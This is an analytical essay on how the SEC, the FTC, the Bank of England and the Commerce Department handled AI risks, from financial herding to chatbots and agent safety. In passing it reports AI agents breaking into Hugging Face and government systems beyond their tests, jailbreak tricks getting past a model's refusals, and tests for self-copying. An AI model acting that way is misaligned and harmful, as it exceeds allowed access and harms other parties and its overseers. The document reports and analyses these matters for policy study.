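Gensler was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he and Lily Bailey, his research assistant, published *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). Deep learning is the branch of AI in which many layers of simple calculations find patterns in large amounts of data. Gensler and Bailey argued that its wide use in finance could make firms more alike and more dependent on one another, and that rules written for older methods would probably be inadequate. Bailey later joined Gensler at the SEC as special assistant to the chief of staff.

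Gensler and Bailey argued that firms tend to train their models on the same datasets because a few suppliers control many of the most useful ones. They expected such models to make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", according to passages quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023). They added that the people who build the models tend to have similar training, and that records from phones or wearable devices don't go back far enough to cover a full cycle of boom and bust, which could leave many models with the same lack of data on crashes.

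An example shows why similar predictions matter. Suppose 100 funds each hold $1 billion of the same bonds, and each fund's model wrongly signals "sell" on one trading day in twenty. Other investors can buy just under $20 billion of the bonds in a day before the price drops sharply.

| Funds sharing one model | Average sales per day | Chance of sales of $20 billion or more on a given day | Typical sales on such a day |
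|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | About 1 in 10 million | $20 billion |
| 40 | $5 billion | 1 in 20 | $43 billion |
| All 100 | $5 billion | 1 in 20 | $100 billion |

Each model is wrong equally often in all three cases, so a supervisor who inspected one fund at a time would find no difference between the cases.

Once sales exceed what buyers can absorb, the price falls, and models that follow prices signal more selling. A fund that bought its $1 billion of bonds with $900 million of borrowed money loses half its own capital if the price drops by 5%, and its lenders may demand repayment. If they do, the fund has to sell whatever it can, which spreads losses to firms that never used the model.

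Meng and Chen (2026) express a similar idea as a formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. They multiply together the share of the market that uses AI, the correlation between the AI signals, and the strength of the feedback from predictions to the market, then divide by a measure of how far trades move prices. If the signals are uncorrelated, the result is zero no matter how many firms use AI.

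The main dispute is therefore whether the signals would be correlated. Angelo Calvello, who co-founded an investment firm that uses deep learning, argues in Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* that they would not be. He says managers choose their own data, model design and training schedule, so two models would rarely match. Calvello thinks older quantitative funds, which rely on a few standard formulas, are more likely to herd, and cites the "quant quake" of August 2007, when many of them lost money at once.

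Calvello is right that herding is older than AI, and Gensler and Bailey acknowledged the 2007 episode. But different designs don't guarantee different predictions. At the Bank of England, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues trained models on the same data with slightly different settings and got different explanations but similar predictions (*Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, 2023). Calvello's argument also applies mainly to firms that build their own models, and by 2023 Gensler was more worried about firms that build on the same base model from an outside supplier.

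The type of AI seems to matter too. A May 2026 research bulletin from the European Central Bank (ECB) describes a simulation in which AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Those that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Those run by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, never withdrew from a sound fund but were hard to predict when its condition was middling.

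Gensler and Bailey suggested several remedies, including more capital for firms that use deep learning and checking its results against a simpler, explainable model, but they thought all the remedies together would be "insufficient to the task". They also warned that regulation could make the problem worse if it led every firm to adopt the same approved methods or suppliers.

### From the paper to the proposal

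The 2023 proposal grew out of the SEC's work on trading apps. In January 2021 small investors using phone apps drove up the share price of GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer, and many lost money when the price collapsed. The SEC asked for comments on apps that prompt people to trade, and its staff reported on the GameStop episode that October. Gensler's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) credits that work and does not mention his paper.

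In *Isaac Newton to AI* (2023), a speech to the National Press Club on 17 July, Gensler treated conflicts of interest and herding as separate problems. He put conflicts of interest under "micro" risks and said he had asked his staff for rule proposals on them. He put herding under "macro" risks and said only that it would need "new thinking on system-wide or macro-prudential policy interventions". Macro-prudential policy aims to keep the whole financial system stable, rather than individual firms.

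Nine days later the Commission voted three to two, along party lines, to propose the conflicts rule, according to NAPA, an association of retirement-plan advisers. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) gives the example of a firm whose software writes investment advice and sends it through a chatbot and phone notifications. If the software has drifted towards investments that earn the firm more, biased advice can reach many customers before anyone notices.

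A firm would have had to examine every covered technology it used with investors and test it for conflicts of interest. A conflict would have existed whenever the technology took the firm's interests into account. If it put those interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it to the investor would not have been enough. The firm would also have needed written procedures, a review at least once a year, and records of all this work.

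The SEC defined the covered technology very broadly, to include any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" that predicts, guides or directs investors' behaviour or outcomes. The agency said it wanted to be neutral between technologies, and confirmed that a spreadsheet could qualify if a firm used it to recommend a mix of assets.

### The objections

The two Republican commissioners focused on this definition. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, called it "breathtakingly broad" and suggested that it might extend to an abacus. Firms would have to document why a desk calculator had no conflict of interest. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, asked how a firm could be sure it had found one conflicted factor among thousands in a complex model. The SEC estimated that a firm with complex technology would need 350 hours in the first year and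 175 a year afterwards, and Peirce found this estimate hard to reconcile with the procedures the SEC described.

Peirce also objected to the SEC's dismissal of disclosure, because American securities law largely assumes that informed investors can decide for themselves. The Consumer Federation of America (2023), which supported the proposal, replied that conflicts built into software are too complex and change too quickly for most investors to protect themselves. This argument seems right for an app that adjusts its prompts to each user, but not for a spreadsheet.

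Uyeda's most useful point was that the proposal overlapped with existing rules. Since 2019 a separate SEC rule had required brokers to act in customers' best interest when they recommended an investment, and advisers already owed their clients a similar duty. The main gap was in prompts and designs that encourage trading without recommending anything, and Uyeda said the SEC should have written a narrower rule to fill it. Uyeda, who voted against the proposal, also remarked that AI might harm the integrity of markets but that the proposal dealt with conflicts the agency had already covered, which was the same mismatch that troubled Gensler.

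The SEC received nearly 100 written comments by the October deadline, most of them from opponents in the industry, according to *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors* by SIFMA, the main lobby for brokers and investment banks and itself an opponent. Thirteen trade groups called the proposal "outright hostile to the use of technology" and predicted it would work as a ban, Hilton reports in *Industry accuses SEC of 'outright hostile' regulatory approach to technology*. The hedge funds' lobby, MFA, complained that the SEC was applying protections meant for small investors to managers who serve pension funds and endowments. MFA also expected the cost to drive smaller firms out of business. If MFA was right, the rule could have left more of the market relying on fewer models, which is what Gensler and Bailey had warned about.

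Another trade group argued that the SEC had no statutory authority for the proposal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What They're Saying*. The argument grew stronger in June 2024, when a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rules for private funds. The court held that one provision the SEC had relied on, which was also the basis for the proposed rule on advisers, applied only to retail customers.

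Republicans in Congress began attacking the proposal in September 2023, when four of them wrote to Gensler that its real purpose was to rewrite existing rules (Office of Congresswoman Ann Wagner's *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal* (2023)). In May 2024 two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Mark Warner, joined Republicans Mike Rounds and Mike Crapo in asking him to withdraw it. They said the SEC should propose it again only after fixing "significant flaws to core elements" (Office of Senator Rounds' *Rounds, Heinrich, Crapo and Warner Direct SEC to Withdraw Predictive Data Analytics*).

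Gensler refused to withdraw the proposal but told his staff to consider a modified version, according to Mulholland's *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*. The SEC's 2024 agenda set October as the target for a new draft, but it never appeared. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, and Gensler left office on Inauguration Day.

At an SEC meeting on AI in March 2025, Peirce said that the agency had tried to regulate "broadly and clumsily" (*Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*, 2025). In June the SEC, by then chaired by Paul Atkins, withdrew the proposal and thirteen others. Any future action would need a new proposal, according to the withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (SEC, 2025).

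### Authorities that watch the whole system

Gensler never presented the conflicts rule as an answer to herding. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that a crisis caused by AI was "nearly unavoidable" without further regulation, and that the proposed rule did not solve this "horizontal issue" (The Hill's *AI-caused financial crisis 'nearly unavoidable' without regulation* (2023)). He said that most financial regulation concerns individual institutions. FedScoop's *SEC Chair Gensler sounds alarm on risks of large AI-fueled financial models* reports that in January 2024 he acknowledged that financial regulators had no oversight of the large AI models and said he would "stick to our lane".

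Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to deal with risks that cross agency boundaries. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the SEC and the other main financial agencies. The council can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision, but only if most of its business is financial, which rules out the developers of general AI models. In December 2023 Gensler told the council that its member agencies "generally regulate particular entities or activities" and would have to consider how the whole system depended on one model or data supplier (*Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council*). The council's annual report that month was the first to list AI as a vulnerability. Two years later Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, set up a working group on AI to look at its benefits for the financial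 system as well as its risks.

The Bank of England has a broader remit than the SEC. By law, its Financial Policy Committee must identify and reduce risks to the financial system as a whole. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, argued in a 2024 speech that AI trading programs could make markets "brittle and highly correlated", and that their incentives might conflict with the public interest (FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*). A program rewarded for profit might learn, for example, that sharp price swings increase its profits. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, took up the subject that autumn.

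In April 2025 the committee published a report on AI in the financial system, warning, much as Gensler and Bailey had, that firms using advanced AI could take similar positions and then act alike in a crisis, making the shock worse. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how British financial firms behave, 75% of firms said they already used AI. The three most common suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named. But the committee decided to monitor the risk and did not propose limits.

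Under rules that took effect in January 2025, British regulators can also set requirements for outside technology suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical. The rules mainly address outages and cyberattacks. A model that ran without faults but gave a thousand firms the same bad advice would not clearly break them. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee criticised the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see what happened. It noted that the Treasury had not yet designated any supplier, and asked for AI-specific stress tests.

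International work has mostly consisted of research and monitoring. In summer 2025, economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, called for urgent coordination (Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*). That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of the largest economies, reported on how authorities could track the use of AI. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has chaired the board since 2025. In May 2026, a conference panel was still discussing whether common AI models could cause new forms of herding (Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session 4*, 2026).

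### Mandate or politics?

The SEC's mandate explains better than politics why it proposed no rule on herding. The SEC had powers over brokers and advisers who mistreat investors, and Gensler had a staff report on GameStop that called for using them. The agency had no power over the companies that build AI models, and no obvious way to order one adviser to use a different model because too many others had chosen the same one. In July 2023 Gensler had a majority on the Commission and controlled its agenda. Unlike Brooksley Born in 1998, he did not face a Treasury and a Federal Reserve trying to stop him.

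Still, the SEC could have done more about herding. Large hedge funds already file confidential reports with the agency to help the oversight council watch for systemic risk, and Gensler could have proposed adding a question about which AI models and data suppliers they relied on. In October 2022 the SEC had proposed that investment advisers vet the outside suppliers of their essential services and identify them to the agency. That rule would not have prevented herding, but it might have revealed how many advisers depended on the same supplier, much as NHTSA's order revealed crashes. The SEC withdrew it in the same notice as the conflicts rule.

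The conflicts rule was within the SEC's usual territory, at least for retail customers. The change of administration ended it. Most of the other thirteen proposals had nothing to do with AI, so the new leadership was probably clearing away its predecessors' work in general. But before the election, two Democratic senators had already asked for the rule's withdrawal and Gensler's own staff were redrafting it, mainly because the SEC had chosen such a broad definition.

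If the Democrats had won in 2024, the SEC might well have adopted a narrower conflicts rule. That rule would have made brokers' apps fairer, but many firms could still have relied on the same model. The mismatch between a conflicts rule and the risk of herding explains the failure to address that risk better than politics does. Politics and poor drafting explain why the rule was lost.

The Bank of England's experience suggests that a suitable mandate is not enough either. Its officials have the mandate that Gensler lacked, and they have produced surveys, speeches and a report. But they have not limited how far firms may depend on one model. Such a limit would be hard to justify while nobody has measured how much trading any single model influences.

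## The Federal Trade Commission and AI, from biased algorithms to autonomous agents

The FTC has power over the companies that build AI models, which Gary Gensler did not, because Section 5 of its statute bans unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses that deal with consumers. Congress did not change that wording between 2020 and 2026, while the agency went from a Republican chair to two Democrats and back to a Republican. In that time the FTC dropped its work on racially biased algorithms, kept suing companies over false claims about AI, and took up children's use of chatbots. By the autumn of 2026 it was also investigating the makers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of these agents had broken into another company's computers.

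### Slaughter and biased algorithms

In April 2020 Andrew Smith, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under a Republican chairman, advised companies on the agency's blog to be open about their use of algorithms and to check that the results were fair. A year later Elisa Jillson, an FTC lawyer, went further on the same blog, writing that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could break Section 5 and telling companies not to exaggerate how unbiased their algorithms' results were. On this reading, the bias would be an unfair practice, and a false claim to be unbiased would be a deceptive one.

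Jillson's post appeared while Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, was acting chair. Slaughter had been giving speeches about algorithms since early 2020, and in August 2021 she published an article, *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, with two of her staff. She argued that developers cause harm when they train algorithms on skewed data, draw conclusions the data do not support, or release products without enough testing. Even a neutral-looking measure can stand in for race. In 2019 researchers had found that an algorithm American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care favoured white patients over equally ill Black ones, because it predicted what each patient would cost and the health system had spent less on Black patients.

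This kind of bias meets part of the legal test for unfairness, since patients who don't know they have a score cannot avoid being harmed by it. The FTC would still have to prove that the injury was substantial and that no benefit outweighed it, which is difficult when the same algorithm helps many people. Slaughter wanted the FTC to combine Section 5 with laws it already enforced on discrimination in lending and errors in consumer reports.

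### Orders to delete models

In January 2021, shortly before Slaughter became acting chair, all five commissioners voted to settle with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but switched it on by default for most of them. Everalbum also used their photos to develop face-recognition software that it sold to businesses. The order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos.

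The agency used the remedy again in March 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which it accused of collecting data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without their parents' consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms it had derived from the data.

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because a company gives up something it gained by breaking the law. The FTC did not have to show that either company's model was inaccurate, biased or dangerous. The remedy is severe, more so than anything Italy's regulator demanded of OpenAI, but it does not apply to a company that trains a dangerous model on lawfully obtained data.

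### Khan's enforcement

Lina Khan, a law professor known for her criticism of Amazon, chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025. She argued in the New York Times in May 2023 that the agency could already act against AI that helped fraudsters, discriminated against people or strengthened dominant companies. She wrote that officials had let the social media companies grow unchecked in the 2000s and should not repeat that mistake. The week before, she and officials from three other federal bodies had declared that existing law contained no exemption for AI.

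Khan's staff sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information that summer. They asked about ChatGPT's false statements about real people and the data breach that had prompted Italy's order. The Commission brought no case from the inquiry before Khan left.

The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closest to putting Slaughter's ideas into practice. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. It relied on poor pictures from security cameras and employees' phones, and never tested how often the system was wrong. In one five-day period the system issued more than 900 alerts for the same photograph in over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle. Employees responding to alerts followed customers, searched them or called the police, and once stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said false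 matches were more common in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairness. The injuries were searches and public accusations of theft, and shoppers could not avoid them because Rite Aid had not told them about the system. The racial pattern made the conduct worse, but the agency could probably have won without it. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. All three sitting commissioners were Democrats, so their unanimous vote is not evidence of what Republicans would have supported.

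Two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, joined the commission in the spring of 2024. That September the agency announced five AI cases at once. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one. Three were against sellers of online businesses who had promised AI would help buyers earn large incomes. All five commissioners supported these four cases, which needed only the theory the FTC had used against GeoCities in 1998, that the company had misled its customers.

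### Ferguson's dissent in Rytr

The fifth case, against Rytr, split the Commission three to two. Rytr sold a writing assistant with dozens of functions, one of which generated customer reviews. From very little input, it produced detailed reviews containing particulars the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of them. According to the law firm Proskauer, the FTC alleged that the reviews "would almost certainly be false" for anyone who published them and that the function had almost no legitimate use. The agency accused Rytr of supplying others with the means to deceive. The settlement imposed no fine but barred Rytr from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews.

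Ferguson dissented, joined by Holyoak. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury, and that the agency should not punish a developer because others could misuse a tool with many uses. He wrote that the majority's approach risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

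Ferguson had the better argument on evidence. The FTC had counted the reviews subscribers generated but had not shown that anyone posted a false one, though its investigators could have searched for them online. He was less convincing on general-purpose tools, since the order did not restrict Rytr's other functions. The review function invented details instead of just tidying up honest reviews, which could be a reasonable use of AI.

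### What Ferguson removed and what he kept

Donald Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. In March the FTC deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most of them from Khan's time, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, which relied on reporting by Wired. The agency took down at least three more posts on AI that August and September. One, from January 2025, listed illegal discrimination among the harms of AI. Another argued for models whose trained parameters anyone can download, which Trump's AI Action Plan had endorsed in July. Ferguson's staff may therefore have chosen which posts to delete partly based on who wrote them.

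The Rytr order, unlike the posts, was legally binding and was due to last twenty years. The Action Plan directed the FTC to review earlier Commissions' orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, a year after making the Rytr order final, the Commission set it aside, finding that the complaint had not shown a violation of Section 5. Christopher Mufarrige, who ran the consumer protection bureau, said that condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" was inconsistent with the law. The Commission could set the order aside by its own vote because it had issued it. It would have needed a judge's agreement to lift the Rite Aid ban, which a federal court had entered, but Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025.

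The Commission continued to pursue false advertising cases. Ferguson had voted for the DoNotPay complaint, and the Commission finalized its order in that case in February 2025. It then acted against Workado, which had claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, although the detector was only 53% accurate in a test on general writing.

Ferguson had also objected in January 2025 to part of a staff report on partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. He found the report useful but disagreed with a section in which staff speculated about effects on competition. He repeated his view from the Rytr case that the industry needed "the space to realize its full potential".

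### Companion chatbots and children

In September 2025 the FTC opened a compulsory 6(b) study of chatbots that act as friends or confidants. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency wanted to know how the companies test chatbots for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from users' attention, how they approve invented characters, and what they tell parents. Ferguson said that the study would show what steps companies were taking to protect children and that the United States should keep its lead in the industry.

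The vote was three to nothing, but all three commissioners were Republicans. Trump had dismissed the two Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March. The January 2025 vote to strengthen the children's privacy rule, which all five commissioners supported, is better evidence of agreement between the parties. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to AI companies about the danger chatbots posed to children. Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors. The parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI that month.

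Ferguson's position had also changed. In the last days of Khan's chairmanship, the Commission referred to the Justice Department a complaint that Snap's chatbot, My AI, put young users at risk. Ferguson did not take part in the vote and called the complaint an "affront to the Constitution". Eight months later, he sent Snap questions on much the same subject as part of a study. A study was easier for him to accept because it involved no accusation, and public alarm that August had made the subject hard to ignore.

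The FTC had not yet published its report on the study in June 2026, when Ferguson told Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, that it could give legislators better evidence than anecdotes and well-publicised tragedies. He said it would also guide the FTC's enforcement against chatbot companies, which he signalled would begin cautiously. By August, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, who works for a technology think tank, argues that many of them copy age checks and blanket bans that did not work for social media. The study could test that claim, since the agency asked companies how they enforce their own age limits, but more states will legislate without its findings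 the longer the report takes.

### Bias as a question of accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It argues that companies sell chatbots as helpful, so customers expect the most accurate answers, and a company that steers its model towards another aim without saying so is probably deceiving them. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the agency presented the problem largely as political bias.

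The theory is close to Jillson's in 2021, since in both cases a company misleads people by letting them think its product is neutral. But the purpose had changed. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. His order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force models to give false results. Under Slaughter the agency had treated biased algorithms as a possible violation of Section 5, but the White House now wanted to use Section 5 against a state law meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

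In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC's AI policy proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer, and argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about a model's output. In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined others in asking the agency to withdraw the AI proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that government cannot make itself the arbiter of truth.

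The proposed policy statement is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's dissent in Rytr. He opposed punishing a company for a function that produced false reviews because nobody had shown that the reviews misled anyone. The statement would presume deception across all general-purpose chatbots, also without an example of someone misled.

### Hugging Face and Ferguson's warning

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More incidents became public over the summer, and in the autumn OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also hacked two Australian government agencies.

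On 15 September, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and exemptions from competition law so that they could agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. At a Reuters event ten days later, he said it was too early for new laws because product liability and consumer protection law might be enough. He also criticised people who describe agents as if they were human, because this draws attention away from the company responsible. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

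Five days after that, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic (the company behind the chatbot Claude) and other developers, as well as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first official American regulatory action on rogue agents. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the investigation was already under way before the break-in. An official told Reuters that Ferguson had been worried about the companies before the incident, which made the matter more urgent. In Kingdon's terms, Ferguson used an alarming event to advance a project he already had.

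On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it uses to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

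In an interview for ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Khan said the public should take the investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because Ferguson had said that the president alone decides what the agency does. Her distrust has some basis because Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, so he is investigating companies that he helps the president supervise.

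Khan and Ferguson nevertheless agree that existing law applies to AI. Khan used this premise in 2023 to justify more enforcement, while Ferguson used it in 2026 to argue that Congress need not act yet. Khan has never treated existing law as sufficient. In October she said that accepting the industry's claim that existing law doesn't cover it would repeat the mistake made with social media, but she also said that "Congress needs to legislate".

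### Why bias guidance did not last

Partisan disagreement helps explain which AI risks the FTC kept on its agenda. Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that flirts with a child or an agent that breaks into a computer, but the parties disagree over whether unequal results are wrong in themselves. Many Republicans believe that an algorithm that produces different results for different races breaks no law unless someone intended the difference. Dramatic events alone cannot explain the agenda, because the bias cases also had victims, including the girl whom Rite Aid's staff searched.

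Republican commissioners had resisted using Section 5 even against fairly plain discrimination. In 2022 the FTC accused Passport, a group of car dealers near Washington, of charging Black and Latino customers more. Both Republicans then on the Commission objected to treating this as an unfair practice under Section 5, arguing that Congress had written separate laws on discrimination. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results alone. If Ferguson had kept the guidance on biased algorithms, he would have contradicted the president who appointed him.

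Child safety had firmer legal support, because Congress had passed a children's privacy law in 1998 for the FTC to enforce. The issue also suited conservatives who distrust large technology companies. Holding companies liable for their agents appealed to the Trump administration because, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House wanted to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. An FTC investigation let it respond to the hacks without asking Congress to act.

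Whether the FTC's work lasted depended more on politics than on the form it took. The guidance on bias was mostly blog posts, which are easy to delete, but Ferguson's Commission also lifted the Rytr order, which was final. A new chair could act on bias again, because the wording of Section 5 has not changed.

### Can Section 5 reach general-purpose AI?

Ferguson argued in Rytr that a developer should not be held responsible for what customers might do with a tool that has many uses. This remains a good objection to much of what people ask of the FTC. Almost any capable model can write a fraudulent email, and if that made the model unlawful, nobody could legally sell a capable model.

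The Hugging Face break-in is a different case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Consumer protection law also suits this case better than the main American hacking statute, which applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to make companies liable for their agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. A company that set its agents a test and did not expect them to leave it may not have intended a break-in, but the FTC does not need to prove intent under Section 5.

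One of the FTC's two possible theories is deception, which would explain why it asked for marketing materials. If a company told customers that it kept its tests secure, and did not, it broke a promise much as GeoCities did. On 29 September leading developers also signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and Trump called them "morally" binding. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could enforce them, as it once enforced the privacy notices that websites posted voluntarily. The agency would have to show that a promise made to a president mattered to people choosing a chatbot, and it is far from certain that it could.

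The other theory is unfairness. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel company Wyndham, whose poor security had allowed criminals to steal guests' card details. If a company can be liable for failing to stop thieves, it should arguably also be liable for failing to contain its own agents. The FTC would still need to show a substantial injury to consumers, and the direct victim here was another company.

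The hardest case is when an agent does something that the customer running it never asked for. Ferguson's comparison with a tool assumes that the tool did as it was told, so it does not settle whether the customer or the developer should pay when an agent does otherwise. Car-safety regulators would call such behaviour a defect and make the manufacturer recall the product, but Section 5 has no such concept. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds that existing law may give no clear answer.

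Even if the FTC won a case, the remedy might be limited. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to make its data security reasonable without saying what that required. An order to contain agents would have to specify the safeguards, and the FTC would need staff who know which ones work. The FTC could then bind the companies it had sued, but Section 5 doesn't give it the power to make every developer test a model before release.

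## Testing of frontier AI models inside the US Commerce Department

The federal office that tests AI models before their release is in the Commerce Department and, unlike the FTC, has no power over the companies that make them. Since 2024 it has tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. No statute makes a regulator responsible for those dangers or for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The testing has continued through a change of president and two changes to the office's name, probably in part because companies can refuse it.

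### Raimondo's institute

Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's commerce secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 at an international summit hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park. Two days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order directing federal agencies to address the risks of AI. Raimondo put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and helps industries agree on technical standards. NIST cannot fine a company or ban a product. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had directed it to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, and the institute had little other authority. But companies were used to working with NIST, and it was easier for them to hand an unreleased model to an agency that could not punish them.

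Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on Biden's order, as director. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led NIST's work on a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety in April 2024. He had helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers at OpenAI, and had founded the research group that METR, a non-profit that tests models, grew out of.

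Christiano had long warned that advanced AI might escape human control. Shortly before Raimondo appointed him, the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the planned appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophe, would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity.

A Senate committee approved a bill in July 2024 to establish the institute in law, but Congress never passed it. The institute therefore depended on the commerce secretary's support, and a later secretary could change it without a rulemaking.

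### What the testers could find out

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It then worked with its British counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The American testers also tried publicly known tricks to get around Sonnet's refusals, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have withheld.

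The two institutes published these results only after the models were on sale, and the companies did not have to change anything. A poor score is also weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not have found the best way to use the model. Refusals also hide what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore often give the testers versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

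### The proposal to require reports

Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, tried to make disclosure compulsory. In September 2024 it proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Biden's order had told the department to use the act to obtain reports from AI developers. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies, and the bureau had long used it to survey defence suppliers.

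The rule would have covered owners of very large computing clusters and any company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which was probably more than any released model had used. The bureau estimated that at most fifteen companies qualified. Each quarter they would have had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their own safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find flaws in software or copy itself. The proposal was probably the closest a federal agency had come to a binding rule on loss of human control, though it would only have required companies to report what they knew.

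Critics objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in an emergency, and that the president was using it to supervise a new technology. The *Loper Bright* decision had strengthened their objection that June by ending judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. But the bureau was asking only for information, which Section 705 expressly mentions, and the armed forces were already buying AI.

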